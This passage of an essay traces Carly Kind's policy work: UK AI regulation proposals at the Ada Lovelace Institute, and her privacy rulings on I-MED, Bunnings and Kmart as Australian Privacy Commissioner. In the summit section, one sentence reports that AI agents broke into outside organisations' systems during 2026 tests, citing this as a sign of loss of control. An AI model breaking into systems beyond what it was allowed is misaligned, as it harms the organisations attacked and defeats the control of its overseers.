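Data protection and equality law required some checks before the employer switched the system on, but neither would have ruled it out. The ICO and the Equality and Human Rights Commission could in theory have stepped in, though AWO thought this unlikely because both lack the information, powers and staff. A worker trying to find out what happened gets little help from employment law beyond its rules on pay statements. The worker has a legal claim if the system discriminated or misused personal data, or in some cases if they were an employee and lost their job. Worse working conditions alone give no claim. AWO judged it impractical for workers to pursue a claim, which means bringing a civil case over the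 data or going to an employment tribunal, where the right to claim can depend on employment status or on a protected characteristic such as race or sex.

The other two people in AWO's analysis have better routes to redress. A mortgage applicant whose lender analyses biometric data can go to the Financial Ombudsman for free, but would struggle to find out that the analysis had caused any harm. A benefits claimant who gets bad advice from a government chatbot can appeal, although AWO thought a regulator was very unlikely to prevent the bad advice.

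To fill these gaps, the Institute proposed a pilot "AI ombudsman" to take up people's complaints and tell the government what they revealed. It also wanted a legal duty on regulators to apply the principles and report their progress to Parliament, more money for regulators, and compulsory reporting by developers of foundation models. A survey it had published in June gave these proposals some support, with 62 per cent of respondents saying that laws and regulations would make them more comfortable with AI and 59 per cent saying the same of a clear way to appeal to a human.

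An ombudsman alone would do little for the shift worker, who has no legal right for the ombudsman to uphold. A new right would depend on a separate recommendation, to review existing rights and legislate for new ones where necessary. The recommendations are also worded too softly. A minister can agree to "explore" an ombudsman, "review" the enforcement of existing law and "consider" public investment in AI without changing anything.

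The Institute's firmest request was to rethink the data protection bill then before Parliament, which would have loosened the limits on automated decisions. The 2025 act loosened those limits anyway.

Ministers replied to the consultation in February 2024, keeping the principles and offering regulators £10 million. In the Ada Lovelace Institute (2024) statement, Birtwistle credited ministers with building up expertise but called the approach "all eyes, no hands", because the government could now watch for risks and had few powers to act on them. There was still no one responsible for applying the principles in workplaces or the benefits system. Ministers were open to legislation once certain conditions had been met, but Birtwistle thought this risked being too late.

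### Foundation models in government

In October 2023, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Foundation models in the public sector* reported that individual officials and council staff were using ChatGPT informally, without waiting for a policy. Authorised use was limited to demonstrations, prototypes and proofs of concept, as Tech Monitor noted. People had suggested using the models to analyse documents, support decisions and answer the public's questions. The Institute called the promised benefits "unproven", in a passage that Computer Weekly quoted, and said they "remain speculative".

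Its advice to councils, according to The MJ, was to start by considering the alternatives to a foundation model. This improves on Kind's 2020 essay, which did not cover what would replace a bad system. A council that wants to answer routine questions about bin collections might do better with a search page that gives the same correct answer every time. But a model can be the better option if the current service is a phone line that nobody answers.

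The Institute also commissioned barristers from Cloisters chambers to examine how UK legislation and guidance dealt with foundation models. According to Cloisters, they found significant omissions.

### "Safe before sale"

At Chatham House, Kind had asked for a proper process between the lab and the public. The Ada Lovelace Institute proposed one in *Safe before sale* in December 2023. Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop wrote it after interviewing 20 experts and reviewing the literature on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical devices.

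The FDA sorts products by risk. For the riskiest devices (Class III), it agrees with the developer on how to test the product, and the developer must then produce evidence that it is safe and works. The developer must pass "approval gates" before testing the device on people and again before selling it. The FDA can inspect the developer's data and systems. Once the device is on sale, the developer must report failures to a central register, and it faces large fines if it breaks the rules.

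Stein and Dunlop thought foundation models were at least as complex as Class III devices and potentially as dangerous. Adapted to AI, their scheme would run roughly as follows:

1. The developer tells the regulator before starting a large training run.
2. It documents the model and its training data, tests what the model can do and assesses the risks.
3. Outside auditors examine the model, and the regulator decides whether the developer may release it.
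4. For high-risk uses such as medicine, the regulator for that sector also has to approve the product built on the model.
5. After release, developers and the companies using the model report incidents and near misses. They must restrict or withdraw a model that proves harmful.

The third step would change the most, because it would put the burden of proof on the developer. At present, a regulator generally has to show that something has gone wrong.

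It is hard to decide what a foundation model must do to pass, because it has no single purpose. A drug treats a named condition, so a trial can show whether it works. The AI Now Institute (2024), a US research group, argued that FDA-style checks suit finished applications best and may raise "potentially intractable challenges" for the underlying model. Stein and Dunlop admitted that the FDA mostly judges products in narrow settings and that risk modelling for foundation models was poor or non-existent. They wanted new testing methods, closer monitoring after release and the second gate in step four. I think AI Now's objection is stronger against tests of effectiveness than against tests of safety. Nobody can show that a general model "works", but a regulator could still refuse to approve one that gives usable help with a biological weapon, whatever its other uses.

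Compliance would also be expensive, which might protect the largest companies from competition. Stein and Dunlop suggested lighter rules for smaller firms with fewer users. That makes sense for harms that grow with the number of users, such as biased advice, but less sense for weapons, because one user is enough to cause the harm.

To reduce the regulator's dependence on industry for expertise, Stein and Dunlop proposed independent evaluators and a well-funded regulator, partly paid for by large developers. For scale, they cited the UK's Civil Aviation Authority, which had revenue of £140 million and more than 1,000 staff. By comparison, the government's £10 million was for all the existing regulators together.

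### What the summit was for

Rishi Sunak's government held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, had described it as "aimed specifically at frontier AI", according to Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023). Anthony Aguirre, who organised the March letter calling for a pause, told Axios he was "pretty hopeful" about the summit.

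The Institute's case for a different agenda came from Davies and Birtwistle (2023), in *Seizing the ‘AI moment’*, eight weeks before the summit. They wanted "AI safety" to cover four kinds of harm:

- accidents, when a system fails or behaves in an unexpected way
- misuse, such as deliberate misinformation
- supply chain harms, including bad working conditions and the misuse of personal data in building AI
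- structural harms, such as a few companies gaining too much economic power

They thought "frontier" was a poor target for regulation. There was no agreed test for which models counted, some people in the industry claimed that no model in use qualified, and the frontier would keep moving. Their research also suggested that the risk depends heavily on where people use a system. An old and fairly crude model can do serious damage in the wrong place, and could harm someone like AWO's shift worker.

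Davies and Birtwistle added that this "need not be a zero-sum game". They argued that testing before release, accountability for developers and public involvement would help with most kinds of risk. The Institute had similarly argued in July that the same institutions would provide solutions to both familiar and "existential" harms, in particular regulators able to look at developers directly.

Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre who attended the first day, defended the summit in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*. He argued that the internet's designers never held a meeting like this about security, and that everyone now suffers cyber attacks as a result. The summit included China, and 28 governments signed a declaration. It also created a group of officials who would meet again in South Korea and France. Martin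 thought the realistic alternative was no summit, though he conceded that the agreements contained little detail.

Martin was sceptical of the extinction argument, though. He recalled that governments had prepared for a "Cyber Pearl Harbor" that never came while neglecting the ordinary software flaws behind everyday data theft, and he feared they would make the same mistake with AI. He also thought that AI's problems were largely separate, because managing job losses has little in common with controlling military systems. If so, Davies and Birtwistle were too optimistic about shared solutions. I think they were right about powers over developers, since a regulator that can demand test results can ask about both bias and bioweapons. But much of the Institute's July list doesn't address both kinds of risk. An ombudsman for workers would do nothing about bioweapons, and would compete with measures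 that do for money and parliamentary time.

More than 100 AI professors signed a statement in May 2023 calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Brauner and Chan (2023), who had helped to collect the signatures, explained in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that many signatories feared people might build systems they could not control, in this decade or the following ones. They responded to the charge that this was industry hype by saying that most signatories were academics who did not work for industry. In their title, they also say that people should keep talking about present harms.

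Those who want catastrophic risk to come first can go further and argue that redress is no use after a catastrophe, so governments have to act before they have the kind of evidence that exists for biased hiring software. Courts and regulators, however weak, can at least deal with present harms, whereas in 2023 almost nobody outside the companies was testing the most powerful models. On this view, the two-day summit was right to focus on frontier AI. The opposite view has also lasted. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) argued that more urgent harms should come first, especially when researchers are short of resources.

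Davies and Birtwistle had warned that a narrow definition of safety would focus attention "only on challenges that remain speculative". In 2026 AI agents broke into outside organisations' systems during tests, so loss of control over AI is no longer merely speculative, although extinction is still a forecast. The broad definition has held up rather well, because its first category already included systems "acting in unanticipated ways". The incidents are a bigger problem for *Safe before sale*. The FDA requires companies to get permission before testing a risky device on people, but Stein and Dunlop's 16 recommendations put the approval gate just before release, when a dangerous test may already have happened.

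### UK regulation since the summit

The UK had no general AI act at the start of 2023 and still had none at the start of 2026. In August 2025 the government was preparing to consult on a bill, according to MLex's *UK AI bill must address who defines AI safety, think tank says* (2025), and the Institute published five tests for it. One test concerned who decides what "safe AI" means, which had been disputed since before the Bletchley Park summit.

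That December the Institute and AWO repeated their 2023 exercise with four new cases, this time about AI assistants. They concluded that the law in England and Wales offers "no meaningful protection" against the harm these assistants can cause, as MLex's *UK law inadequate for protection against advanced AI assistants, study finds* (2025) reported.

Existing regulators have continued to work within their own fields, much as the white paper intended. The medicines regulator, the MHRA, has launched a "sandbox" where companies can test AI for drug development under its supervision, and the science minister praised the UK's "pro-innovation regulation". In an August 2026 foreword to Open Rights Group's *AI and the UK Public Sector* (2026), the MP Victoria Collins was still urging ministers to act. She cited warnings from the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as fraud and the scraping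 of artists' work.

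## Privacy Commissioner of Australia, 2024–2026

About ten weeks into her term, Kind told privacy professionals in Sydney that it was "no coincidence" she had taken the job while reform of the Privacy Act was on the agenda. She expected the reforms to do more for children and vulnerable groups, and to give the OAIC the powers to become "a more enforcement-focused regulator". As commissioner she could order a company to stop a practice, whereas at the Institute she could only make recommendations, which ministers often ignored.

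Kind's powers are limited. According to the OAIC's *Guidance on privacy and developing and training generative AI models*, the Privacy Act covers federal agencies, organisations with an annual turnover above A$3 million and some smaller ones, including foreign companies that do business in Australia. It protects only personal information, which is information about an identified or reasonably identifiable person. After an investigation, Kind can make a determination, a formal ruling with orders, but a company can ask the Administrative Review Tribunal to decide the matter afresh. Only a court can impose large penalties. The IAPP's *OAIC's privacy sweep highlights new enforcement powers, in-person data collection concerns* reported that amendments passed in late 2024 added powers of entry, search and seizure, and allowed public inquiries if the minister approves or directs them. The OAIC does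 not license AI systems before launch, so Kind has no equivalent of the approval gates that the Institute proposed in 2023.

In the Sydney speech she also said that individuals needed more help against large technology companies, because a few companies held "immense power" and people still felt they had little control over their privacy, though they cared about it more than they used to. She wanted privacy regulators to work with competition regulators on this, and she criticised companies for using consent "as a gateway to problematic privacy practices". Someone who clicks "agree" has rarely read the terms and cannot negotiate them. She favoured a reform that would require companies to handle data in a way that is "fair and reasonable", whatever the customer had agreed to.

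One objection is that such a test lets a regulator overrule people who are happy to trade their data for a free service. Kind had partly answered this in 2020, when she told MPs that many people have no real alternative to Facebook. But consent was still central to her first big case as commissioner.

### The October 2024 guides

On 21 October 2024 the OAIC published two guides that explained how the Act applies to AI without making new law. One was for organisations that train generative models and the other was for those that buy AI products.

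The developers' guide also covers fine-tuning, which means adapting an existing model with a smaller dataset. It warns that developers can't assume they may use data just because it is on the public web. They have to check whether the data includes personal information, and they may need to delete some of it. Sensitive information, such as a person's health or political opinions, generally requires consent. Many photographs of people contain sensitive information, so scraping them may be unlawful. Covert scraping can also be unfair in itself. Invented statements about a real person in a model's output also count as personal information, and developers must take reasonable steps to ensure that the personal information they use and disclose is accurate.

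The rules are just as difficult for a company that already has the data. A social network that wants to train a model on its users' old posts, for example, needs their consent or an exception. The main exception applies if users would reasonably have expected this use and it is related to the purpose for which the company collected the posts (directly related, if the information is sensitive). The OAIC warned that this will often be hard to establish. It advised companies in doubt to seek consent "and/or" offer an opt-out, but elsewhere in the same guide it advised them to do both. Many people never change a default setting, so a company that offers only an opt-out will probably still be able to use most of its data.

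Buyers have fewer duties. According to Corrs Chambers Westgarth's *The crossroads of AI and privacy compliance*, they need consent to put sensitive information into an AI product unless an exception applies, must take reasonable steps to check the accuracy of its output, and should update their privacy policies. Gordon and Burrett (2024), in *OAIC clarifies artificial intelligence (AI) privacy obligations*, also highlighted the advice to assess the effect on privacy before introducing a system and to keep personal information out of publicly available chatbots.

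The Future of Privacy Forum's *OAIC's Dual AI Guidelines Set New Standards for Privacy Protection in Australia* described the guides as a shift from enforcement to "proactive guidance". Eight days after the guides came out, Kind ruled against Bunnings, one of the country's best-known retailers.

### I-MED and the patient scans

Kind's most detailed published examination of AI training concerned I-MED, Australia's largest radiology network, and ended without a ruling. In September 2024 the media reported that I-MED, which has 250 clinics, had given patients' scans to Annalise.ai to train a diagnostic model. I-MED had set up Annalise.ai with the AI firm Harrison.ai. The OAIC's *Report into preliminary inquiries of I-MED*, published on 31 July 2025, confirmed that the scans had been shared for this purpose. Between April 2020 and January 2022 I-MED shared fewer than 30 million patient studies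 (a study is all the images from one session) and a similar number of written reports, without telling the patients or asking for their consent.

It did not have to if the data was no longer personal information. Before sharing the data, I-MED had

- separated it from the original records and scanned it with text recognition software
- replaced names, addresses, phone numbers and patient numbers with coded values, a technique called hashing
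- moved dates by a random amount
- grouped some details into broad categories so that unusual patients did not stand out
- blacked out text in and around the edges of the images.

I-MED's contract banned Annalise.ai from identifying patients or passing the data on. Annalise.ai still received a few records containing personal details. It reported these, and the companies deleted or de-identified them.

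Under the legal test, information stops being personal if identifying someone from it is so impractical that there is almost no likelihood of it happening. Kind was satisfied that I-MED had met this test and closed the inquiries without opening an investigation.

She also wrote that the case showed how "good governance and planning for privacy" can support new technology, but the report stated that it was not an endorsement of I-MED. Her caution makes sense because the OAIC had tested so little. It had not compelled the companies to produce documents, and its staff had checked only samples the companies supplied. Kind can still investigate I-MED over this or any other matter.

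The legal answer also leaves patients with no say. On the day the report came out, Kind cited a survey in which 83 per cent of Australians agreed that companies should ask before training AI on their data. I-MED had not asked, and the Act did not require it to. Under the Institute's 2022 scheme for NHS scans, a workshop of patients would at least have considered such a project. Asking the patients behind millions of old scans would have been slow, though, and those who replied might not have been typical. The resulting model can help detect conditions on a chest X-ray in under ten seconds, according to InnovationAus' *Privacy regulator clears I-MED over consent-free sharing with AI startup*.

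### Facial recognition in shops

Between November 2018 and November 2021, the hardware chain Bunnings used facial recognition in 63 of its stores to compare everyone who walked in with a list of people it considered a threat. The system alerted a small group of staff to any match. If there was no match, it deleted the data after an average of 4.17 milliseconds, according to King & Wood Mallesons' *Proceed with caution! Privacy lessons from Bunnings & Privacy Commissioner*.

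The Act generally requires consent to collect biometric information, and Bunnings did not have it. Bunnings relied on exceptions for companies that reasonably believe the collection is necessary to deal with unlawful activity or a serious threat to someone's safety. Its managing director, Mike Schneider, maintained that the company had used the system only to protect people and the business, never for marketing, according to FST Media's *OAIC rules against Bunnings over use of facial recognition tech*.

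Kind rejected the exceptions in October 2024. In *Facial recognition technology in retail settings after the Bunnings decision*, she explained that she had considered whether the system suited its purpose, whether something less intrusive would do, and whether the benefits outweighed the intrusion. The system could recognise only known offenders, who were a small part of the security problem, and a mask could defeat it. To find these offenders, Bunnings had scanned probably hundreds of thousands of people without their knowledge. "We can't change our face," she said in the OAIC's *Bunnings breached Australians' privacy with facial recognition tool*. She also found that Bunnings had not properly told customers about the system, had omitted it from its privacy policies and had lacked adequate procedures. According to the OAIC's *Bunnings determination*, she ordered the company not to repeat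 the conduct, to publish a statement about it and to destroy any remaining data after a year.

On 4 February 2026 the tribunal overturned the main finding (Klimt, Brown and Suzuki, 2026, *Bunnings "wins" appeal on Facial Recognition Technology*). The tribunal applied Kind's three considerations but reached the opposite conclusion, for two main reasons.

One reason was that the tribunal defined the problem more narrowly than Kind had. She had judged the system against all crime in the stores, including crime by first-time offenders. The tribunal judged it against repeat offending by known people, whom no other security measure could identify in the same way. The other reason was the legal standard, which required the tribunal to decide only whether Bunnings had reasonable grounds to believe facial recognition was necessary, not whether it was. The tribunal gave weight to the level of violence,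 the size of the stores, the sale of axes there and the quick deletion of data.

Both definitions of the problem have a weakness. If a company can define its problem as recognising known faces, facial recognition will nearly always look like the only solution. But Kind's definition makes any single security measure look inadequate, because guards and locked cabinets also deal with only part of the crime.

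The tribunal agreed with Kind on other issues. It found that holding a face in a computer's memory for milliseconds counts as collecting it, that Bunnings should have done a formal privacy assessment first, and that the company's notices and policies were inadequate. When Bunnings argued that publicity would tip off offenders, the tribunal answered that a warning can deter them.

Kind did not appeal. In the OAIC's *Privacy Commissioner statement on Administrative Review Tribunal's Bunnings decision*, she advised retailers to treat the ruling as "a useful case study, rather than a green light". Critics worried that retailers would treat it as a green light, a fear expressed in the title of Monash University's *Bunnings decision may open door to facial recognition surveillance free-for-all*. The tribunal made this a guidance decision, so its non-judicial members must generally take it into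 account in similar cases.

The next test is Kmart, a discount department store that used facial recognition in 28 stores from June 2020 to July 2022, mostly to catch people returning goods fraudulently. Kind ruled against it in August 2025. She compared the estimated value of the fraud with Kmart's profits and decided that the company could not "have reasonably believed" the benefits outweighed the effect on privacy, as SBS News' *Unlawful* reported. Kmart said it was disappointed and called the project a limited trial. Its case looks weaker than Bunnings's because fraud at a returns counter is less serious than violence against staff, but the tribunal has already been more generous than Kind about what a retailer may reasonably believe.

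Kind denied that her two rulings amounted to a ban on facial recognition. In *Is there a place for facial recognition in Australian society*, she listed some factors she would consider in future cases, such as whether people have to visit the place in daily life and whether a company is using the technology only because it costs less than staff. The OAIC has since updated its guidance to match the Bunnings ruling, and the tribunal will hear the Kmart case in early 2027, according to the OAIC's *Privacy Commissioner publishes updated guidance on facial recognition in retail spaces*.

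The Bunnings ruling came more than seven years after the company first switched the cameras on. Under the biometrics act that the Institute proposed for the UK in 2022, a regulator would have decided before the launch whether Bunnings could use them.

### Penalties and the first notices

Until 2024, the OAIC had few options between making a determination, which carries no fine, and asking a court for heavy penalties, which were available mainly for serious or repeated breaches. Parliament had raised the maximum penalty for those breaches in 2022 from A$2.22 million to A$50 million or more, InnovationAus reported.

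The 2024 amendments filled the gap with two lower tiers, described in McCullough Robertson's *Privacy enforcement in Australia* (2025). For a non-serious breach of privacy, the OAIC can now ask a court for a penalty, which it says can reach A$660,000. For certain technical breaches, such as a privacy policy that lacks required information, it can act without a court. It can issue a compliance notice ordering the organisation to fix the problem, or an infringement notice demanding payment of up to A$66,000. It can also issue an infringement notice to an organisation that ignores a compliance notice.

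The OAIC (2026) announced its first notices of both kinds on 3 December 2026. They followed a sweep, begun in January, of the privacy policies of about 60 businesses that collect information in person. The sectors included pharmacies, car rental companies, pawnbrokers and estate agents, according to the National Law Review. Crotty (2026), in *Agencies on notice as privacy watchdog cracks down on personal data handling*, reported that one estate agent's policy mentioned gathering information through "conversations [with] our representatives" but not that the agent collected people's details at open houses, or why.

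The OAIC can issue these notices quickly because it only has to read the policy, not prove that anybody suffered harm. But a business can publish an accurate policy and still mishandle its customers' data, and A$66,000 would be a small sum for a company the size of Bunnings.

### Automated decisions, children and age checks

From 10 December 2026, another of the 2024 amendments requires an organisation to disclose in its privacy policy if it uses software to make, or contribute materially to, decisions that significantly affect people's rights or interests. The policy must list the kinds of decisions and personal information involved (Neely, 2026, *Your privacy policy is now a penalty exposure*). Kind published a blog post on the new rules, *Bringing transparency to invisible decisions*, two days before they took effect.

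The duty applies even where a person makes the final decision, according to HopgoodGanim Lawyers' *The looming December 2026 privacy changes*. This closes a gap like the one Ofqual relied on for its 2020 exam grades.

The 2024 amendments give people less information about automated decisions than Kind wanted. In 2020 she told MPs that people should be able to get a human explanation of a decision. In May 2024 she expected a right to request "meaningful information" about how automated decisions are made. The government had agreed to this right, along with several other reforms, in full or in principle, but the amendments did not include it. An applicant can now learn from a bank's privacy policy that software helps to assess loans, but not why their own application was refused.

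The same amendments required the OAIC to produce a Children's Online Privacy Code by 10 December 2026. The code is to set out how the privacy principles apply to social media, apps and websites that children are likely to use.

Australia also has a minimum age of 16 for social media accounts. Since December 2025, platforms have had to take reasonable steps to keep younger children off, which in practice means checking adults' ages too. This creates a new reason to collect everyone's data, so Parliament set limits. Platforms must destroy information collected for an age check once they have used it for that purpose, need clear consent to use it for anything else, and may not make government ID the only way to prove age. The OAIC enforces these privacy rules, and a separate regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, enforces the age limit.

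### The productivity dispute

In 2025 the Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, was studying how Australia could benefit more from data and AI. Kind wrote in a blog post that large technology companies had told the inquiry that enforcing robust privacy laws might "imperil their ability to develop AI tools". She argued that AI would not deliver its economic benefits unless the public trusted it, and cited I-MED as a company that had developed AI within the law.

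Her evidence for the importance of trust came mainly from surveys. 83 per cent of people wanted companies to seek consent before training AI on their data, and 84 per cent wanted more control over how organisations collect and use their information. People also ranked privacy third, after quality and price, among the things that matter when choosing a product.

These figures are good evidence that Australians want stronger protection, but weaker evidence for her economic argument. People can tell an interviewer that companies should ask first without giving anything up. The surveys did not measure whether people avoid AI tools they distrust, or whether stricter enforcement would make them use more. An MP made a similar point to Kind in 2020, and she admitted that she had no figures on how people behave. Answers also depend on how a question is worded. Kind has cited a finding that only 3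 per cent of Australians think it fair for retailers to require biometric information from customers. A question about spotting people who have attacked staff might get a very different answer.

Trends are more informative, provided the question stays the same. The share of Australians who named facial recognition among the biggest privacy risks rose from 27 per cent in 2023 to 45 per cent in 2026, although publicity about Kind's own cases may have contributed to the increase.

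The companies' claim also has gaps. The October 2024 guides make clear that privacy rules can deprive developers of useful data, but that does not establish how much productivity Australia would lose. The I-MED case shows that a company can train a model on a huge dataset without breaking the Act. The case is less helpful for general-purpose chatbots, because removing every identifiable person from scraped web text is much harder than removing names from X-rays.

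### The draft privacy bill

On 31 August 2026 the government published a draft of the Privacy Amendment (Personal Data Protection) Bill. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Modernising Australia's privacy laws for the digital age* (2026), it would

- require companies to meet a "fair and reasonable" test when they handle personal information
- let people ask large platforms, such as social media and search companies, to erase their data
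- set stricter standards for consent, with no hidden terms or take-it-or-leave-it conditions
- stop businesses from trading in personal information without clear permission.

The public had less than three weeks to comment. *Privacy Reform*, from the Attorney-General's Department, gave 18 September as the closing date and noted that the bill was subject to further government consideration.

Kind had argued for the first of these measures long before the draft appeared. In her May 2024 speech she called the fair and reasonable test "a new keystone of Australia's privacy framework" and hoped it would let Australia "leapfrog" other countries. The test would also bring the law closer to the question in her 2020 essay of whether anyone should be using a system at all. Much of a case can now depend on whether a company had consent or an exception. Under the new test she could look directly at what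 the company did with people's data.

Businesses can fairly complain that the new "fair and reasonable" test is vague. Kind herself asked for specific standards in 2020. In the Bunnings case, she and the tribunal used the same three considerations and still disagreed, so companies may have to wait for several more rulings before they know what the test allows.
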